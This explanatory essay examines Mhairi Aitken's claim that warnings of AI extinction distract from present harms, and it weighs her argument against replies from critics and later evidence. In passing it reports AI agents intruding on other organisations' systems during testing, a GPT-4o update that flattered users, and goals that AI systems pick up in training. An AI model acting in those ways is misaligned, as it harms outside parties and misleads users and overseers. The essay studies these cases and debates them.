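# Mhairi Aitken's argument that talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms

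## Who Mhairi Aitken is and how her argument took shape

Mhairi Aitken is a sociologist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 she has argued that warnings of human extinction from AI distract the public and governments from harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fake content and exploited labour. She adds that the distraction suits the companies that build these systems. Many people made similar arguments in 2023, but Aitken's is among the bluntest because she holds that the threat of extinction is unreal, not merely remote or uncertain.

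Her research covers the social and ethical side of data and AI, particularly how the public can take part in decisions about them. According to an Advertising Week profile, she held a research fellowship at the University of Edinburgh and then worked at Newcastle University on a project about machine learning in banking. She became an ethics fellow in the Turing Institute's public policy programme, which works on how governments use and regulate AI. She also does stand-up comedy about AI. Thinking Digital's conference biography describes her as a regular at the Cabaret of Dangerous Ideas, a series of shows at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe.

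Her interest in public engagement explains part of her argument. In Research Live's *Mhairi Aitken in seven* (2023), a short interview, she urges organisations to talk early on to "impacted communities", her term for the people an AI system affects, whether or not they use it. She thinks nobody needs technical expertise to join that conversation, since people decide what to build and where to use it. In her view, talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks) changes the subject and makes AI seem too difficult for ordinary people to discuss.

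### The events of spring 2023

The background to Aitken's argument begins with OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It also asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which Brookings, a Washington think tank, identifies as the letter's main concern. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the letter, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

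In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google to warn about the technology's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published the one-sentence extinction statement. Its signatories call "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Hinton, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and more than 350 others.

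The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* explained that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The brevity helped to gather names, but it also left critics with no particular scenario to examine, so much of the argument that followed was about the signatories' motives and the effects of their warning.

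An existential risk is a risk of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, with extinction the most extreme case. Many of the warnings about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, and the superintelligence that might come after it. AI safety is the research community that works mainly on severe risks from more capable systems, while AI ethics, the community Aitken belongs to, works mainly on present harms. These labels are rough, since people in AI ethics also worry about fairly speculative matters, such as the concentration of power, and people in AI safety usually have ethical reasons for their work.

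### Her statements, from the first reaction to the 2024 paper

Aitken's earliest known comment on the extinction statement appears in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a round-up of comments from UK academics that the Science Media Centre, a London press office for science, collected for journalists. She called the idea that AI might outgrow and threaten humanity "unrealistic" and then "false". She thought technology companies' alarm was "serving as a distraction technique", whereas some people thought the companies were raising it because they could see how fast the field was moving. In her view, presenting AI itself as the danger drew attention away from the people and organisations that develop it. She was especially worried about the timing, because governments were drafting their first rules for AI.

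The other experts in the round-up were split. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, agreed with her on both points. He saw no evidence of an existential threat and complained that the search for one distracts from biased systems in policing and hiring. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, also worried about distraction but did not rule out extinction, which she called less likely than serious damage to democracy. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London wanted the risk of extinction "discussed and mitigated", but gave priority to people's misuse of AI. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds, then on secondment to the Turing Institute, expected AGI to arrive eventually and thought the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now". Aitken's scepticism was therefore not the common view among British academics, even those with ties to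 her own institute.

In June 2023 Aitken made the argument in a comment piece for *New Scientist*. She wrote that the claims about extinction were frightening because they were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations about the impacts of AI", not because they were true. The magazine had printed the opposite case two months before, in *Facing AI extinction* by the AI researcher David Krueger (2023). Krueger began with the White House press secretary, who could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. He answered that it was not crazy, and asked why so many of his colleagues played the danger down.

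Also in June, in an interview with the *Daily Mirror*, a mass-market newspaper, Aitken urged Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, to put real risks first. Sunak did so only in part. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, he quoted the extinction statement in full and credited it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. But he called losing control of AI the "most unlikely" of the dangers and raised it only after cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, some of which are close to what Aitken had in mind.

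*AI is a Human Endeavor* (Aitken, 2023), an interview for people who build AI systems, is her fullest statement of the argument. The organisers of the ML Conference put it online on 29 August, and it covers the claimed existential threat, AI companies, present harms and the regulation she would like to see. The interview probably took place some weeks earlier, since she treats Altman's May and June tour of Europe as recent news. When the interviewer from devmio, a publisher for software developers, asked whether AGI would ever be possible, she said no, arguing that computer programs only do what people program them to do. She called the claims of an existential threat "a deliberate distraction" from the regulation of current AI practices.

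In the same interview, Aitken acknowledged that she had seen more emphasis on regulating AI in the UK over the preceding weeks and months, and she suspected that this came at least partly from large technology companies and their talk of existential risk. She called the discussions themselves "a positive thing" but objected to their focus. This complicates the idea that talk of extinction is a distraction. If the warnings drew politicians to AI regulation, they may have brought some attention to present harms too, and the question becomes how the increased attention was divided.

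By the autumn she sounded milder. Her interview with Research Live first ran in the October issue of *Impact*, a magazine for market researchers, and went online on 20 November. In it, she first grants that it is right to discuss the risks of AI, so long as they are real. She blames "recent media coverage" for the emphasis on far-fetched scenarios, which she says shifts attention away from the decisions of big technology companies, but she does not say that the companies planned this. That October she also gave a public lecture on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Its announcement in the University of Bristol's *The Turing Lectures* mentions disinformation campaigns, deepfakes and online harassment.

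Two conference talks are harder to place in the development of her argument. At Thinking Digital, a technology conference in the north of England, she spoke under the title "What We're Getting Wrong About the Real Threats of AI". In their summary, the organisers offer another explanation for the popularity of the extinction story, that sensational claims earn clicks and revenue for commercial media. That is the organisers' wording and may not be hers. The Scottish AI Summit's *Mhairi Aitken* lists the other talk as "Selling AI: the hype, the FOMO [fear of missing out] and the fear factor". She gave it in 2023, possibly before the extinction statement. If so, she was already treating fear as a form of marketing when the statement was published.

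The last item is an academic paper, *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, which reviews research on the harms and risks of these models. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues presented it in June 2024 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Aitken is one of twelve authors and not one of the three leads, so the wording of any one sentence may not be hers. The paper describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that the most influential governments and summits focus on. It discusses the extinction statement directly and calls the research behind such claims "scant and broadly disputed".

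### What changed along the way

The claim about the threat itself became weaker between the first reaction and the paper. In May 2023 Aitken called the story false, and by August she was saying that AGI will never be possible. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use words like "speculative" and "hypothetical", which a person could accept while still believing that the risk is real and understudied. Saying that the research is thin is easier to defend than saying that AGI is impossible, because it only requires describing the research as it stood in 2024, not making a prediction about all future technology.

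The account of who is responsible also changed. In the summer of 2023, Aitken attributed the "deliberate" "technique" to the big technology companies. In the *Impact* interview, she placed the immediate blame on the media. The paper attributes the visibility gap to a convergence of "power dynamics, private interests, and geopolitical priorities", which requires no plan on anybody's part. This version is easier to defend because interests can align without anyone acting in bad faith. The shift doesn't prove that Aitken changed her mind. Twelve people writing for a peer-reviewed conference tend to use more careful language than one person talking to a journalist, and she does not seem to have withdrawn her earlier claims.

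Aitken has consistently called on regulators to focus on harms that people can observe now and to hold organisations accountable for them.

### Since 2024

Aitken appears to have made no public statement about extinction risk in 2025 or 2026. Her work had shifted to children and AI. By September 2024 she was a senior ethics fellow leading research on the subject, according to the University of Glasgow's *Mhairi Aitken* (2024), and the university described her the same way in July 2025. At the SXSW London festival in June 2025, she presented a manifesto in which children set out how they want people to develop and use AI, according to the programme entry, SXSW London's *How Do We Make The Future?* (2025).

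She described the research behind this in Rhode Island PBS's *Story in the Public Square 8/31/2025* (2025), a television interview of about 25 minutes in which neither she nor the hosts mentioned extinction. Her team surveyed around 800 children aged 8 to 12 across the UK, along with their parents and 1,000 teachers, and found that about a quarter of the children used generative AI. The researchers also spent six full days running workshops in two Scottish schools. They had expected the children to queue for the AI tools, but the children much preferred paint and plasticine. In 2023 she had recommended the same approach to companies, telling them to ask the people a system affects and to expect surprising answers.

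So the statements that critics can test date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems were far less capable than they are in December 2026. People still make the wider argument. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s. He argues that the cigarette makers sowed doubt about a known harm, while the AI companies fill the discussion with possible future harms.

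### Others who said the same, and the argument in four claims

In June 2023, the month of Aitken's *New Scientist* piece, the editors of *Nature* wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity serves technology companies' agenda and gets in the way of regulating the harms AI does now. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the extinction threat a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American* that August. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard had raised the question of priorities in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the same day as the extinction statement.

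In another essay from that year, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that focusing on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with AI's dangers today. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, so his co-authorship fits poorly with the idea of an industry united behind the extinction story. People inside the companies had reasons to play the threat down as well as up.

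Few of the people who have replied to arguments like Aitken's mention her by name. Separating her argument into four claims helps show which replies apply to it, because some of the claims could be true even if others are false. For example, a company can profit from a true warning, and present harms can be neglected for reasons unrelated to extinction.

1. **The threat is not real.** AGI will never exist, so AI cannot threaten humanity in the way the extinction statement suggests. This is Aitken's own position from the interviews of 2023. The paper of 2024 supports only the weaker claim that the evidence is thin.
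2. **Companies gain from the story.** It draws attention to imagined future machines and away from the decisions that companies are making now. In the stronger form, which she gave in August 2023, the companies tell the story for that purpose.
3. **Present harms are serious and neglected.** People in AI safety can accept the first half of this without giving anything up. The second half is a claim about how much attention and money the harms receive compared with what they deserve.
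4. **The story causes the neglect.** This is the distraction claim: attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources that present harms receive. It is a claim about cause and effect, so it could turn out false even if the other three are true.

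## Why she thinks the threat is unreal and useful to AI companies

In a few sentences of the August 2023 devmio interview, Aitken explained why she thinks the threat is unreal. The interviewer traced the idea of an existential threat to "self-conscious AI", said that people often call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked whether it would ever be possible. Her "no" was therefore partly about self-conscious machines, whereas many people who warn about AGI are talking only about what a machine can do, whether or not it feels anything.

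Aitken argued that AI systems are "still only doing what they're programmed for", and that this will never change, however many things people program them to do. She also argued that a computer program will not develop consciousness or intentions of its own, because "we're not going to get to consciousness through statistics". She said she had never seen compelling evidence that this would happen. She expected large advances in what AI can do, but thought any appearance of intelligence in these systems was an illusion.

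### Programmed or trained

The first argument is true in the sense that a chatbot is software, and the computer that runs it follows instructions that people wrote. But those instructions contain very little about how the chatbot will behave. Engineers write a training procedure, and the model starts out as billions of numbers set more or less at random. The procedure makes the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous amount of text. Further training then rewards the kinds of answers that the developers want. Nobody writes code specifically for answering a question about tax law. Developers can't reliably tell from the finished numbers what the model will do in a new situation, so they have to test it.

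Her argument works only if AI systems do what their developers decided they should do, and often they don't. Getting them to do so is called alignment, which *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes as an unsolved technical problem. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how, in the summer before that paper was written, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computers. The victims of such attacks included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and government websites in Australia and the US. The models involved were not yet on the market, so the damage happened during research and testing.

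Some of this evidence could support Aitken's argument. MacCarthy and Beier blame the companies, which they say ran badly designed experiments without adequate safeguards. In 2023 Aitken treated the idea of AI acting on its own as an excuse for the people who build it, but they can still be responsible for what it does, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite that nobody trained the dog to give.

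### Consciousness and badly specified goals

Aitken may be right that statistics cannot produce consciousness, since nobody has a settled theory of what does. But the usual case for existential risk does not depend on AI being conscious, and people in AI safety had answered this objection well before she raised it. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had argued that a computer would need something like emotions to threaten anyone. Torres (2017) replied in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything.

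Torres's own argument is that the more intelligent a system is, the more it can change its surroundings to reach its goals, whatever they are. If those goals leave out something people care about, people may lose it, just as builders destroy ant colonies to make room for suburbs without hating ants. Such an omission can be quite ordinary, as when a self-driving car is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible but isn't told to avoid running people over.

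In this version the danger comes from a machine that does exactly what it was told, so Aitken's premise that computers do what people program them to do doesn't rule it out. A system may also pick up goals during training that nobody gave it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise this problem against the hope that humanity will survive extremely powerful AI because people have aligned it with human values. A "goal" here can mean any result the system keeps steering towards when circumstances change, as a chess program steers towards checkmate, and need not imply an inner life.

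Torres's comparison with ants is also a weak point in the argument, though Aitken criticized a different one. The comparison assumes that an AI could become as much more powerful than people as people are than insects, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is possible. Torres conceded that superintelligence could turn out to be an over-hyped risk.

### Her prediction and the AI built since

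Aitken placed AGI "in the realm of sci-fi" when the best public model was GPT-4. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by each solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, so no programmer could have written those proofs into the models.

AI systems also learned to work for longer without help. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR ranked tasks, most of them in software, by how long they take skilled people. It found that the length of the tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

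One of OpenAI's mistakes bears more directly on her claim about programming. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model was flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. This behaviour was an unintended result of training, and the company's checks before release had not stopped it.

Good results in mathematics and software don't prove that AGI is coming, because AGI would have to match people at every kind of mental work.

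So her prediction that AGI will never exist has not failed, but the reason she gave for it has, and the prediction now runs against a fast-moving trend. The evidence gives much less support to the claim that extinction is likely. To cause extinction, a system would need goals that conflict with human survival, a way past its developers' tests, and enough control over the physical world to do the damage, and its opponents would have to fail to stop it in time. Richards and colleagues ask the sceptical question of what would make extinction by a rogue AI a realistic threat, and a gold-medal score in mathematics is not an answer. The intrusions of 2026 are somewhat stronger evidence because agents did harm that their operators had not intended, though breaking into a website is far short of causing human extinction.

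### Small probabilities

Anyone who concedes that extinction is possible has to ask how unlikely it must be before people can ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, addresses this question in response to an argument Aitken shares with others, though he does not single her out by name. Price (2023) opens with the *Nature* editorial of that June and a *Washington Post* article that he considers similarly dismissive. He and the historian Matthew Connelly, who now directs the centre, write that the more disastrous a possible failure, "the more improbable it needs to be, before we can safely ignore it". They mention icebergs and frozen O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

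With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction would amount to eight million expected deaths (0.001 × 8 billion), before counting anyone who might have lived later. According to Bryant (2026), in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*, Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it did not matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or 0.1%, since neither was remotely acceptable.

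One problem with such numbers is their source. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Hinton called that "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*. The science writer Philip Ball, who reports both remarks in the magazine *Prospect*, argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that debating the probabilities misses the point, because the industry has already set the terms of the debate. A simpler objection is that anybody can attach 0.1% to any catastrophe they can imagine. People cannot act on all of them, so the rule is only useful where there is some independent reason to think the chance isn't negligible. In 2023 Aitken could say that she had seen no such reason, but this is harder to say after the intrusions of 2026.

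Even so, Price and Connelly's rule is only that people should not ignore the risk. It does not require a government to deal with extinction before discrimination, or specify how to divide a budget between them. A person could accept the rule and keep most of Aitken's priorities.

### What AI researchers worry about

Aitken has some support from AI researchers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers in universities, companies and governments across over 90 countries. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, which was not among the top ten topics. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs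 (7.1%). Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concludes that researchers' concerns are more immediate than the extinction risk in the headlines.

That is a fair conclusion about what comes to researchers' minds first, but it doesn't show that they think the threat is unreal, because nobody asked them that. A researcher who fears mass unemployment most may also believe that AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone. Bias, one of Aitken's main concerns, got 4.5% of the answers and privacy 4.0%, but this doesn't mean that the other researchers consider AI discrimination a myth.

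The result also depends on sorting, because the team counted worries about alignment and control as a separate topic, with 4.0%. Adding them to existential risk gives at most 7.4%, about the same as jobs. The answers also predate the events of 2026. Still, the survey weakens any impression from the extinction statement that AI researchers in general worry a lot about human extinction.

### How companies could gain

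Aitken's second claim is that the story helps AI companies, mainly by shifting blame from them to the technology. If AI itself threatens humanity, attention goes to what a future machine might do rather than to what companies choose now, such as which data to train on or where to sell the product. She told Research Live that the far-fetched scenarios suggest AI "could somehow be accountable for its actions".

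Companies do have ways of shedding responsibility. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Aitken fears this outcome, but the committee blames patchy law, which companies could exploit even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

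She also thinks the companies gain from making AI seem too difficult for public debate. She told devmio that most of the big players push the idea of superintelligence and that this is "closing down the discussions". People who think AI is beyond them leave the decisions to those who claim to understand it, and governments then turn to company executives for advice. Her example was Altman's tour of European capitals. She thinks governments should hear from the communities AI affects instead.

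Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*, their review of the assumptions behind existential risk, that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril adds that within seconds she went on to praise voluntary rules that the companies had designed, which is a strong example for Aitken's side. But the warnings also gave influence to some people outside the companies. Yoshua Bengio, a university computer scientist, later became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI.

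Mulgan (2026) argues in *The AI distraction machine* that technology leaders face a contradiction. They have to tell investors that AI will transform the world, but if it will, private companies hardly seem the right organisations to be in charge of it. He thinks the leaders get around this by backing interesting initiatives that have little effect, such as work on the safety of foundation models, usually in place of legislation. He also lists university ethics centres among the distractions, so his criticism applies to Aitken's own field too.

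### Replies from Hinton and Tegmark

In the autumn of 2023, Hinton responded to this kind of suspicion from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain. Ng had hinted that large companies were warning of danger because rules would spare them competition from open-source models, which anyone can download. Hinton called this a conspiracy theory and said it did not fit the fact that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. Hogg (2023) reports the exchange in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it is weak evidence about the executives who signed the same statement and kept their jobs.

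The same article reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared fears about AI to old moral panics over video games and the bicycle. Meta had released its Llama 2 model openly that July, and strict rules on powerful models would have been awkward for it. Ng's suspicion fits companies that keep their models closed, but Meta also had a reason to say there was nothing to fear, so anyone who rejects the warnings because of who profits should be equally wary of reassurances like Clegg's.

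Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the opposite accusation to Aitken's. He told the *Guardian* in May 2024 that big technology companies had distracted the world from existential risk, and he compared their lobbying to the way the tobacco industry long delayed rules on smoking. Kayser-Bril also uses the example of cigarette makers, but to argue nearly the opposite. Each could be right about some companies at some times, but they can't both be right about the industry as a whole.

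Companies' actions against their own interests are better evidence than their statements. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a pause on new language models in March 2023 kept to it. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asking the industry to slow down, and Altman had taken his own warning to the Security Council.

Calling for restraint is easier for a company than practising it, but it would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted to avoid regulation. Hendrix reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown, so such a company could simply have agreed. However, a reputation for caution is useful to a company that sells to governments and banks. The evidence counts somewhat against the strong claim that the story is a deliberate trick, but barely affects the weaker claim that companies benefit from it.

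### Motive and truth

Some of Aitken's allies have moved to a weaker claim. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story's power and used it than that they agreed on a plan. Ball goes further and suggests that the technology giants now seem to believe their own myth, which would mean they are not lying.

A company's motive doesn't show whether its warning is true. Firms that sell burglar alarms profit from fear of burglars, but burglary is still a real threat. The motive is a reason to discount the company's word and look for independent evidence, such as tests by outsiders or harm that has already happened. In the 2023 interview, Aitken argued that the threat was never going to be real, so companies had to have another reason for pushing it. That inference depends on her case against the threat, and it weakens once the argument about programming fails.

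By autumn 2026, several writers distrusted the companies but were also concerned about the danger. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that the executives' motives may be self-serving but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Current Affairs uses the companies' warnings against them in the title *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Kayser-Bril's own organisation, AlgorithmWatch, had already said in a September 2025 position paper that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention AGI receives.

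Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute present the current version of Aitken's side of the argument. In *No need to wait for the future* (2023), published in May, two weeks before the extinction statement, they warned against "sci-fi" "dressed up as science" and asked people to concentrate on today's problems. In their October 2026 comment, *AI’s existential crisis* (2026), they argue that if AI companies say their technology could threaten humanity's existence, the people whose money and use keep it going should ask for more in return than a promised boost to the economy. That demand is justified whether the warnings are true, mistaken or cynical, and it doesn't require proof that AGI is impossible.

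## The present harms she wants dealt with first

The harms Aitken lists would need attention even if AGI were certain to arrive, so this part of her argument does not require AGI to be impossible. In her August 2023 interview, published by MLcon, she begins with systems that make decisions about people in policing, immigration, social care and housing. Developers train these systems on historical records, which contain biases. If the police have searched one neighbourhood more than others, for instance, the records will show more crime there, and a program that learns from them will recommend still more searches.

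She also objects that many of these systems are opaque. People have trouble contesting a decision when they don't know how a system reached it, or even that a system was involved. She thinks marginalised communities suffer most, and that few of their members have a say in how the systems are designed.

### From data to injury

At a Glasgow conference in October 2025, Aitken described a girl who asked an image generator for a picture of a girl with brown skin. She repeated the request, but every picture showed a girl with white skin, which she found "distressing", according to Tes' *Educators told to listen to primary pupils' views on AI* (2025).

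The failure probably starts with the pictures and captions, mostly from the web, that developers use for training. If most of the pictures captioned "girl" show white girls, training links the word with white skin. Usually this only affects what the generator draws when nobody mentions skin colour, but a strong enough link can override an explicit request. The child then sees, several times in a row, that a popular tool can't draw somebody who looks like her. The workshops used tools such as ChatGPT and DALL-E, and OpenAI keeps their training data private, so outsiders can't confirm that this failure arose this way.

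Other children had similar experiences. The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025) reports that children of colour often felt frustrated or upset when the tools produced no images that represented them. Children who did not recognise themselves were less keen to use generative AI again. A delegate at the Glasgow conference objected that the technology had since moved on. That is plausible for direct requests, because newer generators follow instructions more closely, but the objection doesn't settle what they draw when a child asks only for "a girl".

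Some of the harms are physical. In Arkansas, a program used a nurse's answers about each disabled person to set their hours of home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who fought the system in a 2016 case and won, says in CXOTalk's *AI FAILURE* that it cut some people's hours in half. Those people developed bedsores because carers could no longer come often enough to turn them in bed. The program followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so biased training data played no part. The case illustrates Aitken's complaint about opacity, since people who lost hours could not find out why.

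CXOTalk's *AI Inequality EXPOSED* reports De Liban's estimate that algorithms help to decide the health care, housing, jobs or benefits of 92 million low-income Americans. The figure covers people exposed to such systems, so the number harmed could be far smaller.

### Her other examples, and what has happened since

Aitken has also warned about chatbots that give dangerous advice on eating disorders. Web text contains plenty of ordinary diet advice, which a chatbot can pass on to somebody with anorexia. In the week of the extinction statement, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, because it had recommended counting calories to people seeking help.

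Training data also explains another of her examples, sexualised images of women. The web contains a lot of pornography, and early image generators sometimes showed women undressed when the user had asked for an ordinary portrait. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were deliberately making it remove the clothes from photographs of real women, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. Better training data won't solve this, because these users want the harmful pictures.

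Aitken worries that voters will believe deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or voices. She also worries that people will start to doubt everything, including genuine recordings, and she considers that very dangerous for democracy.

When Research Live asked Aitken for a little-known social impact of AI, she chose the low-paid work behind it and mentioned workers in Kenya who identified harmful content for less than $2 an hour. To keep abusive text out of a chatbot, developers need a filter trained on thousands of examples that people have read and labelled. *Time* magazine had reported in January 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour for this work, and that some of the passages described child abuse. In April 2025, unions of content moderators from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi to demand better pay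 and mental health care. The workers are therefore better organised than they were in 2023, but their wages may not have risen.

Aitken's allies emphasize surveillance more than she does. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna open with wrongful arrests and "an expanding surveillance dragnet". Aitken never uses the word "surveillance" in the MLcon interview. The closest she comes is objecting to "exploitative data practices" in commercial AI.

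A dispute in 2026 showed that the pressure for surveillance can come from governments. On 27 February, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, banned Anthropic from government contracts. The company had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. Here a company was trying to restrain a government, which is the reverse of what Aitken mostly asks for.

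For children, the harm has spread to products that were barely on sale in 2023. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, covers soft toys and small robots with chatbots inside. The testers tried three and rated the overall risk of such toys "Unacceptable". Some of the toys listen constantly and collect data on children's conversations, which is also a form of surveillance. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes another study, in which a five-year-old told a toy "I love you". The toy's reply began, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided."

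Older children can become attached to ordinary chatbots. Pote (2026) cites a survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said chatting with one felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among vulnerable children. Feeling that way makes bad advice from a chatbot more dangerous, though it is not a harm in itself.

### The 2024 review

Aitken's own list is a selection of examples, but the 2024 paper she co-wrote with Domínguez Hernández and others is closer to a full catalogue. They started from eight papers on the harms of algorithms and followed the references and later citations until they had 64 papers. They also searched five academic databases and kept 114 papers. Eleven papers turned up in both searches, which left 167.

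The team took keywords from each abstract. Three researchers sorted these into categories, and all the co-authors revised the result. The final list had 14 categories, and a paper could count in several.

| Category | Papers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | 72 | Stereotypes, political bias |
| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | 45 | Fake content, manipulation |
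| Unreliable performance | 44 | Inaccurate or toxic answers |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | Phishing, leaks of data |
| Privacy | 29 | Exposure of personal information |
| Systemic social and economic harms | 24 | Inequality, jobs, monopolies |
| Legal and regulatory violations | 21 | Breaches of copyright and data protection |
| Environmental effects | 19 | Damage to ecosystems and animals |
| Misuse | 19 | Biological misuse, illegitimate surveillance |
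| Lock-in and opacity | 15 | Secret or unexplainable systems |
| Overdependence | 11 | Excessive reliance on AI |
| Data harms | 8 | Toxic or poor-quality datasets |
| Value misalignment | 2 | Chatbot answers that clash with users' values |
| Extreme or catastrophic risks | 2 | Irreversible damage to whole societies |

The team also recorded the level at which each harm occurs. Individual harms affect a person's safety, money, dignity or rights, and social harms affect communities, relationships and institutions. Biospheric harms affect ecosystems and the climate, along with people who live near mines and data centres. One fault can do damage at more than one level. A study in the review found that prompts containing the word "Muslim" led language models to produce violent text. This can hurt a Muslim user, and over millions of answers it can harden prejudice against Muslims who have never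 used a chatbot. The team places all 19 misuse papers at the biospheric level, which looks like a slip because it repeats the number for environmental effects.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Many of the papers were preprints that had not been peer reviewed. The team considered only research in English, and the database search ended in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. They did not aim for a systematic review, and their database search excluded books, opinion pieces and reports from outside academia. They treat the papers only as an indicator of the range of concerns researchers raise, so the 72 papers on bias don't show that bias hurts more people than fraud does.

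The exclusions matter most for the last row of the table, because much of the writing on existential risk has appeared in books and on websites, or is about future AI in general rather than foundation models. Some of what people in AI safety fear most, such as help with making biological weapons, also falls under misuse. The count of two papers therefore underestimates how much academic work there was on catastrophe.

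Only one paper dealt with the conditions of data workers and content moderators, and five dealt with illegitimate surveillance. Discussion of extinction can hardly have displaced these subjects, since the literature gave it so little space too.

Measuring the "visibility gap" would require counting the attention each harm receives both in research and in policy discussions such as the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted only the research. In their introduction they assert that policy discussions neglect some harms, citing other critics, but they do not sort summit documents or ministers' speeches into the same 14 categories. Their results show that researchers had many concerns besides catastrophe, but not that governments ignored those concerns.

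### What she wants done

Aitken argues that regulating today's AI would not hold back innovation, because companies know where the limits are when rules are clear, and people don't want harmful innovation anyway. In 2023 she expected the EU's AI Act to set an international standard, as the EU's data protection law had done.

Aitken told Research Live that regulators need enough expertise to check what companies claim, and that they should also be able to anticipate what might be possible "in a year or five years' time". This is hard to reconcile with her complaint about hypothetical risks, because AI changes so fast that anyone looking five years ahead has to consider systems that don't exist yet.

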